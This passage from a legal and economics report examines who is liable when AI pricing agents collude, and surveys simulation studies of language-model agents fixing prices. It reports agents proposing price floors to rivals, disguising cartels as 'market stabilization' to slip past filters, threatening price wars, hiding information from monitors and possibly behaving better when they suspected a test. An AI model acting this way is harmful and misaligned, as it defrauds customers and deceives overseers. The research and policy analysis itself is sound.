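The two views differ most in criminal cases. A court that treats the agent like an employee could attribute to the company what the agent knew and said, including Fable 5's remark that its plan was "technically collusion". If the court treats the agent as a tool, it has no knowledge to attribute, so the prosecutor would need to find a person who knew. The tool view is therefore generally stricter on companies in civil cases and more lenient in criminal ones.

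Neither view helps a company that wants to blame the agent itself.

### Rulings on chatbots and agents

Air Canada denied responsibility for its chatbot's messages in the best-known case of this kind, a claim for C$880, and lost. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. This was wrong, as another page on the site made clear, and the airline refused a refund.

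In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase often misattributed to Air Canada. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

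Moffatt v. Air Canada is a weak precedent for price fixing. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked. The claim was for negligence, and Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. That reasoning does not cover an offer to fix prices, which can be accurate.

More senior courts have since reached similar results. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for misleading claims its chatbot made to consumers, although the practice argued that the chatbot was a third party. Heaton's *You can't blame the AI* (2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court called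 the summaries "the defendant's own statements" and was not persuaded that users could have checked the sources. But Google had both built the system and offered it to the public, so the case gives little guidance on how to divide liability between separate developers and deployers.

US courts are still at an earlier stage. In July 2026, Google failed to end activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The court let the case continue but did not find Google liable.

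The US decision closest to this subject concerns Perplexity's Comet assistant, which logged into people's Amazon accounts, at their request, to browse and buy. Amazon sued under a federal computer-hacking law and won a temporary ban in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as Forkast reports, and held that the user is the one who gains access to Amazon's computers.

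By that reasoning, when a drinks company's agent emails a rival, the company has emailed the rival. However, the shoppers had asked Comet to visit Amazon, whereas nobody asked the drinks company's agent to send the email about a price floor. Alex Goryachev, who writes about technology, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The judges acknowledged that such agents raise questions on which there is almost no case law, and they answered only the ones they had to.

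Another court has used the language of agency instead. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal judge in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software company was an agent of the employers who used it. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the court reasoned that the AI tools could function as the employer's agent. (What that means for companies that build models is a separate question.)

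Laws on electronic contracts support the same conclusion but don't settle the matter. The Connecticut statute that Ayres and Balkin quote lets electronic agents form a contract that no individual knew about. Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Other law determines whether the action is attributable to that person.

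### California bars one defence

Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316 added the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under the law, plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). No defendant was known to have used the forbidden defence successfully, and the committee's main example of an attempt was Air Canada's. Business groups feared that judges would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, and on the fault of others.

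One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, listed price collusion among the harms it had in mind. If a rival accepts the floor email and an overcharged customer sues under California law, the company can't argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that there was no agreement or that nobody could have foreseen the email. The argument about foreseeability gets harder to make as warnings accumulate. For example, the law firm Linklaters warns businesses in a post republished by Lexgo that an agent instructed to optimise prices may identify collusion as the best way to do so.

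AB 316 covers claims by a plaintiff who has suffered harm, so it does little about an offer that the rival ignores. As a state law, it also doesn't govern the FTC's cases under section 5 or claims under the Sherman Act.

### Undertakings and outside providers in the EU

EU competition law applies to *undertakings*. An undertaking is a single economic unit, even if it consists of several people or companies. Employees work under its direction and form part of it, so their anticompetitive conduct is automatically the undertaking's own, as Steptoe explains.

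An outside contractor is different. In a Latvian tender, one company sought help with its bid from a service provider. The company did not know that the provider was also preparing bids for two competitors. The provider used the company's draft prices to prepare the competitors' bids. According to the law firm Noerr, it set one competitor's bid 5% below the company's and the other's a further 5% lower.

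The European Court of Justice ruled on the case, *VM Remonts*, in July 2016. Albert Sanchez-Graells' *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour* quotes the test. A company is liable for a concerted practice because of an independent provider's acts only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The provider was in fact acting under the company's direction or control.
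- The company knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the provider, and intended to contribute to them.
- The company could reasonably have foreseen their anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

A company that runs its own agent will probably not benefit from this test. The Court treated providers separately because they sell their services independently on a market, which a company's own agent does not do. Even if a court compared the agent to a contractor, the company writes the agent's instructions and can switch it off, which looks very much like direction or control.

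The test matters more if a drinks company pays an outside firm to handle its prices and that firm uses an agent. Suppose the firm also serves the machine next door, and its agent uses one client's plans to set the other's price without telling the client whose plans it used. That client is in the position of the Latvian company. The Court said that the condition of intending to contribute is not met when a provider uses a client's sensitive information without telling the client.

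The third condition is the most contested. Albert Sanchez-Graells points out that the Court adapted it from *Anic*, where a company had attended meetings with the other cartel members and could judge what they might do next. A client that has seen nothing cannot make that judgment, and Sanchez-Graells thinks any finding that the client should have foreseen the collusion would be speculation. His criticism is fair for human consultants but less persuasive for agents, because developers and testing companies have published what some models did when told to make money. Those tests show only a general risk, though, and an authority would still have to prove that the company was prepared to accept it.

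Advocate General Wathelet, the Court's adviser in the case, had proposed a stricter rule that would presume the client liable unless it proved, among other things, what precautions it took when it chose and monitored the provider. The Court instead left the burden of proof on the authority.

### One email under three sets of instructions

Suppose a manager at the drinks company gives an agent an email account and control of the machine's price. The agent sends the floor email, and the manager doesn't see it. The goal she typed for the agent affects some legal consequences much more than others.

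| | "Maximize profit" | "Maximize profit and obey competition law" | "Stabilize prices in this market" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order | Likely | Likely | Likely, and easier to justify |
| Triple damages if the rival accepts | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Criminal conviction of the company | Doubtful | More doubtful | A real risk if the rival accepts |
| EU fine if there is a concerted practice | Possible, for negligence | Possible if nobody enforced the instruction | Likely, perhaps for intentional conduct |
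| Manager's own criminal liability | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Possible |

If the rival ignores the email, the FTC can pursue the company under section 5, whichever goal the manager chose. The email has no legitimate purpose, and the company can't give it one by showing the instructions it gave the agent.

If the rival accepts and both machines charge $2.15 for thirty days, buyers overpay by $1,920. Triple damages come to $5,760, and a US plaintiff can collect all of it from either seller. The company makes an extra $960 from the cartel, so it could lose six times what it gained. The wording of the goal does not change the damages, because trebling is automatic once customers prove the violation and their loss.

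Agents in the simulations were told roughly to "maximize profit," the kind of pressure that worried the judges in *Hilton*. The goal is lawful and doesn't mention competitors. Attribution makes the email the company's act, but a criminal case would still require someone who knew what the agreement would do, unless a court attributes the agent's own knowledge to the company.

The manager is fairly safe from personal liability. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Wise* (1962) that officers can be personally guilty under section 1 of the Sherman Act even if they acted only for their company. But the government had charged the officer in that case as someone who "authorized, ordered, or did" some of the illegal acts. Section 14 of the Clayton Act, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted in *United States v. North American Van Lines, Inc.* (1962), uses nearly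 the same words. A manager who asked for a profit did not order a cartel. She would lose much of that protection if she later found the emails and kept the higher price.

Adding "and obey competition law" to an agent's instruction to "maximize profit" protects the company less than its lawyers might hope. Western International was guilty even though its purchasing agent had twice received a much more specific order. If nobody checks whether the model complies, the instruction may even count against the company, because it shows that someone had thought about the risk.

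It does more for the manager. A prosecutor who wants to prove that she intended to fix prices will have to explain why she told the agent not to. In the EU, the instruction is also some evidence that the company was not prepared to accept the risk. (Whether such a sentence changes what agents actually do is a separate, empirical question.)

The instruction to "stabilize prices in this market" can be read as a request to coordinate with rivals, because a single seller can't stabilize a whole market unless its rivals cooperate or follow. Price fixers have often described their aim in these terms. The manager may only have been tired of an agent that changed the price six times a day, but she could have fixed that by asking for a stable price on her own machine. It would also be hard to call the floor email unprompted, because the instructions suggested its purpose.

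A prosecutor would still have to prove that the manager knew the agent would seek an agreement. Her instruction is evidence that she wanted less competition, but she may have expected the agent to pursue that goal lawfully, by raising its price and waiting to see who followed. An earlier message in which she complained to a colleague about the price war would help to prove that she knew, as would proof that she gave the agent the rival's address.

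Companies will rarely be so careless with their wording. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, predict that firms will write "maximize revenue" rather than "collude with competitors". They want firms to disclose the instructions they give pricing agents and to test different wordings before using them. Disclosure would help most in criminal cases, where the manager's words are often the best evidence of what she wanted. In civil cases, careful drafting protects the company much less, because under the rule in *Hilton* it is liable for the email however it worded the instructions.

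### What a mail filter is worth

A filter that blocks the email proposing a price floor before it is sent protects the company better than any argument about who sent it. If the rival never receives the offer, there is no invitation to collude for the FTC to challenge, and the rival has nothing to accept.

To work reliably, the filter should check who will receive a message as well as what it says. Fable 5 considered describing its cartel as "market stabilization", which a search for "price fixing" would miss. As a simple rule, the company could hold every email to a competitor until a person approves it. It could still sell spare stock to a competitor, with a short delay. A person would also need to approve any text the agent publishes.

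If a message gets through anyway, the filter's value depends on the claim:

- Under *Hilton*, it is probably no defence in the United States. The judges did say that telling staff to obey was not enough unless the company also enforced the order "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". A defendant could argue that proper enforcement should therefore clear it. But the court's general rule has no such exception, and in a civil case a filter that failed would not reduce the customers' loss.
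- It helps wherever the law asks whether the company was careless, as it does for EU fines. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, suggests that regulators may hold firms responsible for negligent deployment or a lack of safeguards.
- It can reduce the penalty for a crime. US sentencing guidelines allow a lower fine for a company that had an effective compliance programme when the offence occurred.
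- It is good evidence for the manager, since someone who hopes her agent will form a cartel does not usually block its emails to rivals.

A filter also produces records, which can hurt a company that ignores them. Suppose that in March the filter blocks three proposals from the agent to a rival, and nobody investigates. In April the agent puts a fourth proposal in a product description, and the rival raises its price the next day. The company can no longer claim that it could not have foreseen this. If the manager saw the alerts and chose not to open them, a prosecutor could call that wilful blindness, which would leave her worse off than if she had never received them.

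## Do training and instructions change how often an agent colludes?

Instructions and training both change how high language model agents set their prices, sometimes by a large amount. There is much less research on whether they change how often agents write to their rivals. In most of the experiments below, the agents could only post a price and watch what the other sellers did, so the silent price rise was the only one of the four test messages they could send.

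Some of the findings should carry over to written offers to collude. Anything that makes an agent keener to avoid a price war gives it a reason both to keep its price high and to email its rival. Fable 5 complained about "penny wars" before emailing its rival. But a model that would quietly match a rival's price might still refuse to write the email. Agents can also propose collusion without enforcing it. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), Qwen3-8B agents in a simulated financial market could send one message per round. They proposed acting together 79% to 84% of the time, but none threatened to punish a partner for deviating, and none responded when a partner deviated.

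### Small changes of wording

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two competing GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to supply. Unlike in the drinks example, buyers had some preference between the products, so a seller that charged slightly more than its rival kept some of its customers. Two sellers competing normally should settle at about $1.47, while a monopolist who owned both products would charge about $1.93.

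Every agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit. In 21 runs, the prompt also included an instruction that agents "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In another 21, it instead included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level, but the one about profitability led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

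The reminder about lower prices gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents whose prompt lacked it whether undercutting a rival usually sells more, the agents consistently answered yes. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. Agents with the profitability sentence wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether those notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then charged substantially more. Fish and colleagues write that it is an open question what in a model's training makes it so wary of price wars.

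Garra (2026) repeated the comparison with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. The average price was $1.73 with the profitability sentence and $1.40, which is below the competitive price, with the reminder. The wording therefore affected prices in both models, though the price levels differed. A manager could type either sentence without thinking of a cartel, and a lawyer reviewing the prompt would probably approve both.

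How far ahead an agent looks also affects how much it colludes. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the patience of paired DeepSeek-R1 agents. Prices ended up 22% above the competitive level when both agents were patient, roughly at that level when both cared only about the current round, and 10% above it when the pair was mixed. The drinks example predicts this, since its high price lasts only if *d*, the measure of patience, is at least 0.496. Keppo and colleagues set the equivalent number at 0.95 for the patient agents and zero for the others.

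### Telling an agent not to collude

Keppo and colleagues also tried telling agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents had been charging 57% more than the competitive price. With the instruction, their price fell to about $1.04, which is 29% below the competitive price.

That is a large effect for one instruction, but at $1.04 a seller makes about four cents a unit and gives up roughly 90% of the profit it could earn by competing normally. GPT-5-mini agents charged almost the same price without the instruction when their objective covered only the current round. So the instruction may only have stopped them from trying to hold the price up, and this model prices close to cost when it isn't trying to do that. Keppo and colleagues ran only five games per condition. They also point out that firms may not want to add such an instruction, and that an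 authority may not be able to check whether they did.

The same kind of instruction raised prices when the model was weaker. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in nearly the same market. When they told the model to avoid collusion, the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, and when they added Wikipedia's definition of a cartel, it rose to $2.07. The sellers' profits fell because the agents were now charging more than the most profitable price. Riemer and colleagues think the extra text merely confused the model, and they found that GPT-5.4 responded better to the same prompts.

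A more capable model does not guarantee that instructions will prevent collusion, though. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Two firms each made two products, and the main sign of collusion was that they divided the products between them, much as Opus 5 proposed in the vending machine games. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). A written "constitution" that forbade collusion and market division barely changed the average grade. For pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, it raised the grade from 2.93 to 3.60.

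| Test | Model | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues, instruction to avoid collusion | GPT-5-mini | 57% above the competitive price | 29% below it |
| Riemer and colleagues, instruction to avoid collusion | Small DeepSeek-R1 | $1.67 | $1.90 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, written constitution | Three models and their pairings | Grade 3.10 | Grade 3.02 |
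| Garra, warning that the market is monitored | DeepSeek-V3.1 | $1.73 | $1.58 |

The same OpenAI model therefore responded to a ban in opposite ways in two experiments. The experiments differed in the market, the text of the ban and the measure of collusion, and we can't tell which of these differences explains the opposite results. A company that adds "and obey competition law" to its agent's goal can't assume that the instruction works until it has tested it in conditions close to those in its own market.

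An instruction such as "Never discuss prices with a competitor" should be easier to follow than an instruction not to set collusive prices, because the agent can recognise the forbidden act and a filter can check for it. An agent that can only set prices has to work out which prices would count as collusive, and even economists can't do that without knowing the demand. However, in the experiment that the CMA cites, agents instructed not to share sensitive information hid it in a message about the weather.

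### What reinforcement learning taught the agents

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and training makes the ones that earned higher rewards more likely. Tran and Yu used it to train small models to set prices for profit, then examined what the models had learned.

The paper's starting point is that a high price doesn't prove collusion, though most research in this area treats it as a sign of it. A price can also be high because the agents misunderstand the market or stick to a round number. To an economist, a cartel lasts only if its members punish cheating, as the sellers in the drinks example do when they go back to $1.51.

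To tell these cases apart, Tran and Yu copied a running market, including the agents' notes and the random numbers that would affect their later choices. In one copy they forced an agent to cut its price by 10% for one round, and they left the other copy alone. Any later difference in the rival's price had to come from the cut. They counted the rival as enforcing a cartel only if it responded more strongly than a seller maximising only its current profit would, and if the response made the cut unprofitable.

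What the agents learned depended on the opponent they had trained against:

- Agents that trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup of about half the cost and ignored their rival's price.
- Agents that trained against an opponent that always copied their last price learned to keep prices high, since any cut would come straight back at them. They never learned to punish anyone else's cut.
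- Agents that trained against a cheat, which undercut the monopoly price in about half of all rounds, learned to match its cuts.

Tran and Yu then paired agents from the last two groups with copies of themselves. Both kinds of pair charged about twice the cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, so an observer could not have distinguished them by price. But price cuts were profitable in the pairs trained against the copying opponent, where the rival did not respond, while in the pairs trained against the cheat, the rival matched the cut in full and the agent that made it lost money. This enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

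The agents never discovered the price war that would have stopped the cheat and earned them more. They tried it at most 23 times in about 40,000 replies, so the training had almost nothing to reward. When the researchers forced a price war into one reply in ten, the agents learned to wage one, but mostly only in situations like those where it had been forced. Tran and Yu conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents the behavior their training rivals reward, but only if the agents readily try it.

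If that also holds for messages, training that rewarded profit and included rivals who tended to say yes could make written offers to collude more common. Language model agents rarely start a deterrent price war, but they do propose price floors without prompting, in one case in the first round of a game. Tran and Yu did not test whether training affects such offers. Their trained models are also far smaller than those in the vending machine games, and their results can't explain why Opus 5.5 rejected the kind of cartel that Opus 5 had joined.

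Their definition of collusion is narrower than the law's. Under the law, an agent that proposes a price floor by email has made an invitation to collude, even if it would never enforce the floor.

### Differences between models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, September 2026) tested the cheapest models from four developers in a market with four sellers. Lee scored each market by profit, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a monopolist would earn. When all four sellers ran the same model, Claude averaged 0.79, Gemini 0.72, DeepSeek 0.24 and GPT −0.15. All the models received the same prompt, so the differences came from the models themselves.

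GPT's prices drifted up to an average of $2.62, well above the monopoly price of $2.05, so its negative score does not mean that it competed. The high prices drove away so many buyers that the sellers lost money, and the buyers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel. Claude models also colluded in the vending machine games while GPT-5.5 stayed out, but the resemblance is superficial. GPT-5.5 turned down explicit offers, whereas Lee's GPT agents, which ran the much smaller GPT-5 nano, seem to have just followed whichever price moved last.

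Lee's mixed markets also test Anthropic's view that real rivals will behave less alike because they run different models. On average, mixing models did not significantly reduce collusion, but the result depended on which models were present. A market with two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers scored 0.92, the highest of all, while a market with one seller from each developer scored 0.02. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and soon stopped cutting its price, which raised the other sellers' prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as identical ones.

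The seller that kept the price up did not profit most from it. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged about $1.85 and DeepSeek about $1.79, and the six-cent difference moved a good share of the profit to DeepSeek. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Similarly, Fable 5 started every cartel in the Arena and finished with less money than either rival. Lee warns that an enforcement authority looking for the seller that profited most may find one that never raised its price.

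### Making collusion less profitable

Changing the payoff from collusion has reduced it more reliably than asking agents not to collude. Garra compared three remedies using the prompt with the profitability sentence. The score was based on price, again with 0 for competition and 1 for monopoly. It was 0.57 with no remedy, and a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored reduced it to 0.24.

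The next remedy imitated the damages that a cartel might have to pay. Each round, a program compared the agents' prices with the competitive price and added any overcharge to a running total. It then subtracted an expected penalty from the profit that the agent saw:

reported profit = actual profit − (chance of detection × accumulated overcharge)

The chance of detection rose with the price. Nobody told the agents about the formula linking the two, and their notes contain no clear sign that they noticed it, but the score fell to 0.08.

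Finally, Garra added a third seller that set its price at random around the old competitive level. The score fell to −0.37, meaning that the two agents charged less than ordinary competition would predict. But when Keppo and colleagues added a third patient language model agent, prices rose from 22% to 36% above the competitive level, and they came close to that level only with five sellers. Garra's random seller may have been so effective because it could not be drawn into holding a price. It is also the least practical remedy, because somebody would have to run a real business that way. Garra ran only seven games per condition, with one model.

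Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforcement on a larger scale, with 90 runs for each set of rules. A program monitored the firms' output for signs of market division. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspended the firm. The average grade fell from 3.10 to 1.82. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with only the written constitution and 6% with enforcement.

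The fines are based on the idea that collusion stops being profitable when the chance of being fined multiplied by the fine is at least the gain. In the drinks example, a seller gains $32 a day by charging $2.15 instead of $1.51. If a monitor catches it on one day in four, the fine has to be at least $128.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the enforcement system works. The program fined firms for the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so a firm could improve its score by learning what triggers a fine. Total profits also fell, but partly because of the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

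Both penalty systems also depend on knowing what prices and output would be under competition. That is easy to work out in a simulation where the researcher wrote the demand formula, but very hard in a real market. Neither system would penalize an offer that the rival ignores, because such an offer doesn't change prices or output. To cover those offers, the penalty would have to apply to the message itself.

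### Testing agents before release

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that competition law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms and that authorities should test for them. According to Riemer and colleagues, he grouped the possible ways of enforcing such a rule into those that examine how an algorithm works and those that simulate how it behaves.

The first kind suits a repricer, whose rule may fit on one line. A language model has no such rule to read, and the reasoning it writes while deciding is a poor substitute. Riemer and colleagues altered a DeepSeek model's internal calculations so that it priced almost competitively in some runs and close to a monopolist in others. A second model read the written reasoning and estimated how likely it was that the agent was colluding. Its estimate stayed between 32% and 34% across these runs, and a panel of seven models did no better.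 The intervention was artificial. The experiment by Fish and colleagues shows that an agent's notes can affect its prices, but that doesn't make them a reliable record of why it acted.

Simulation looks more promising, and the copied markets that Tran and Yu used are a careful version of it. Deciding what to prohibit is hard, though. In their market, a seller that only wants to maximise today's profit matches 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut, while the agents that enforced a cartel matched all of it. A ban on matching price cuts would therefore apply to the enforcers, but also to any shop that matches a competitor's sale, which its customers presumably like.

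Riemer and colleagues would go further and require certification. They would assume that reasoning agents collude unless tests show otherwise, and would not let a company use an agent for market decisions until that agent had passed. The tests would have to stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

One objection is that this holds software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow each other's prices. Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerates this in people only because it is hard for them to sustain and hard for courts to prove. That is partly right, but petrol stations may find it easier to sustain because they can see each other's posted prices. Critics also say that simple pricing games exaggerate the danger. The reply is that real markets are more stable and predictable, which should make collusion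 easier. That could be true, but real sellers also differ in what they know. When Keppo and colleagues hid a rival's past prices from one agent, the pair's markup over the competitive price fell from 22% to 7%.

It is also unclear what a certificate should cover. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that how a company sets up its agent can decide the outcome. Agents that chose a price every round after seeing their rival's past prices could keep prices high, while agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competition. Rivals also matter. DeepSeek scored 0.24 in Lee's market when it faced only copies of itself, but 0.87 when half the sellers were Gemini. A developer can test its model in a few standard set-ups, but it can't know which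 set-up a customer will build or which rivals the agent will face.

A test for collusive written offers could be much simpler than a test for collusive pricing. Riemer and colleagues accept that current law can handle chatbots that agree on prices by email, because the emails are direct evidence. A developer could give the model a profit goal, an email account and a few rivals, some of which propose price floors, and count how often the model makes or accepts a collusive offer.

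To be 95% confident that a model offers to collude in fewer than one run in a hundred, the developer would need about 300 runs without a single offer. The Arena games are run in sets of only four or five. The graders would have to recognise hints as well as explicit proposals, and some models, like Opus 4.8, might behave better because they suspected a test.

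## Can the developer of the model be liable?

A developer could be liable for an agent's offer to fix prices, but no legal theory fits well if the developer only trained a general model and sold access to it. Some theories require the developer to have joined a price-fixing plan, or at least to have known that a customer would break the law. Negligence claims don't require either, but courts rarely award negligence damages to people who have only lost money. The risk of liability is greater for a developer that runs a pricing service, pools its customers' data, or calls a model safe after its own tests have shown otherwise.

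If the developer also runs the agent, as Anthropic did in its office shop, it faces the same liability as any other deployer. The case is harder when a drinks company rents the model and gives it a profit goal and an email account, and the agent sends the email proposing a price floor.

### Joining a cartel as its hub

A company can help run a cartel without itself selling anything in the market. US courts compare this kind of cartel to a wheel. The hub is a supplier or adviser that deals with all the competitors, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among them forms the rim. According to the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), plaintiffs have to show an agreement among the competitors before a court will treat the arrangement as automatically illegal.

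RealPage sells software that landlords use to set rents. The United States and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that RealPage collected confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases and renewal offers, and that its software used the data to recommend rents to their rivals. They alleged that built-in rules overrode the software's normal results in ways that tended to raise rents. They also alleged that the landlords knew RealPage had designed the software to align prices, and that they discussed pricing strategy at meetings for its users.

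RealPage's November 2025 settlement is unusually relevant to developers because it has separate rules for training and use. When the software calculates a rent, it can generally rely only on public information and the landlord's own confidential data. When RealPage trains its models, it can use other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least twelve months old and don't come from an active lease. RealPage also can't make it hard for landlords to reject a recommendation. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), but approval did not require the judge to decide whether the original software was illegal. North Carolina was still pursuing its own case, according to WSOC-TV.

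The Las Vegas hotels that won in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025) also used shared pricing software, but the customers who sued them made a much narrower claim. They did not allege that the vendor, Cendyn, used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. On appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, which left only Cendyn's separate licence with each hotel to challenge. Judge Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels hire the same firm and learn that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late check-out, but they still have as much reason to compete.

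He left open what would happen if the software shared hotels' confidential information, and whether a company restrains trade when it hands binding pricing decisions to an outsider. The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in April 2026, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

Three months later, the Third Circuit revived a similar case about casino hotels in Atlantic City, with Cendyn again among the defendants. These plaintiffs did allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential prices and occupancy figures. They also alleged that the hotels accepted about 90% of its recommendations, and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode them. They still have to prove these allegations. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the two appeals courts disagreed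 less about the law than the results suggest, because the plaintiffs had alleged different facts. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that the pooling of confidential data is the deciding factor.

A general language model looks much more like the software in *Gibson*. Suppose both drinks sellers rent the same model. Each agent sees only its own company's instructions and records, and the developer neither recommends a price nor learns what either seller plans to charge. The Third Circuit distinguished Cendyn's software from "identical spreadsheets or pricing formulas", and a shared model with no shared data is close to an identical spreadsheet. Anthropic found that copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so the two prices might match even without shared data, but under *Gibson* rivals may independently choose the same adviser.

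If one agent sends the floor email and the other accepts, the sellers arguably have a rim. The developer still isn't the hub unless it knew of their plan and committed itself to it. Hovenkamp would make it easier to hold a vendor liable by requiring only that each seller commit to charging the price the vendor recommends, even if the sellers never agree with one another. But a developer that recommends no price and asks for no commitment wouldn't be liable under his theory either.

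The *Workday* ruling, which let applicants sue a hiring software company as the employers' agent, is an imperfect precedent for suing a model's developer under section 1. A seller that lets a model set its prices has delegated a job to software, much as those employers did, but the discrimination statutes in that case expressly cover an employer's agents, whereas section 1 requires an agreement to restrain trade.

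The developer would face a greater risk of liability if it trained the model on its customers' current price files, so that the model could draw on one seller's costs when advising another. The risk would also be greater if the developer sold a ready-made pricing agent to every shop on a street and advertised it as a way to end price wars, since that business would be very similar to RealPage's.

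### California's law on common pricing algorithms

AB 325, which amended California's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as "any methodology", including software, that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price". The Division of Petroleum Market Oversight quotes this definition in a letter to the petrol industry, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025).

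A general model inside a pricing agent could meet each part of that definition. Many businesses use the same model, and an agent pricing drinks uses competitor data when it checks the price next door. That price probably counts even though it is public. An earlier draft from the California Legislature (2025) would have banned any pricing algorithm that used or had trained on "nonpublic competitor data", but the final definition refers only to "competitor data". The developer is also a distributor, because distributing includes licensing and providing access through a subscription, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

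The best argument against covering a general model is that the model contains no competitor data. Each seller's agent fetches that data itself and decides what to do with it. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes a legislative analysis saying that the law targets separate firms that use shared algorithms and leaves proprietary tools alone. A model that many firms rent and each configures in its own way has features of both a shared algorithm and a proprietary tool.

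Even if the definition covers the model, selling it is legal unless the developer distributes it as part of a conspiracy or coerces someone into adopting a price that the model recommends. The conspiracy provision raises the question of the hub and the rim again. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) notes that lawmakers dropped the outright ban on algorithms that rely on nonpublic data. A developer could have violated that ban without conspiring with anyone.

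The coercion provision doesn't require an agreement, but it puts deployers at greater risk than developers. When Opus 4.8 told a rival to restore its prices or face a price war, it was pressing that rival to adopt a price the model had chosen. A company whose agent did this in California could be liable even if the rival never agreed, but the model's developer would not have coerced anyone. Hovenkamp thinks the provision would have changed the result in *Gibson*. That seems doubtful, since the hotels were free to reject the recommendations.

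AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because the complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible but need not rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. A developer could therefore spend longer in court before a judge dismisses a weak case. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

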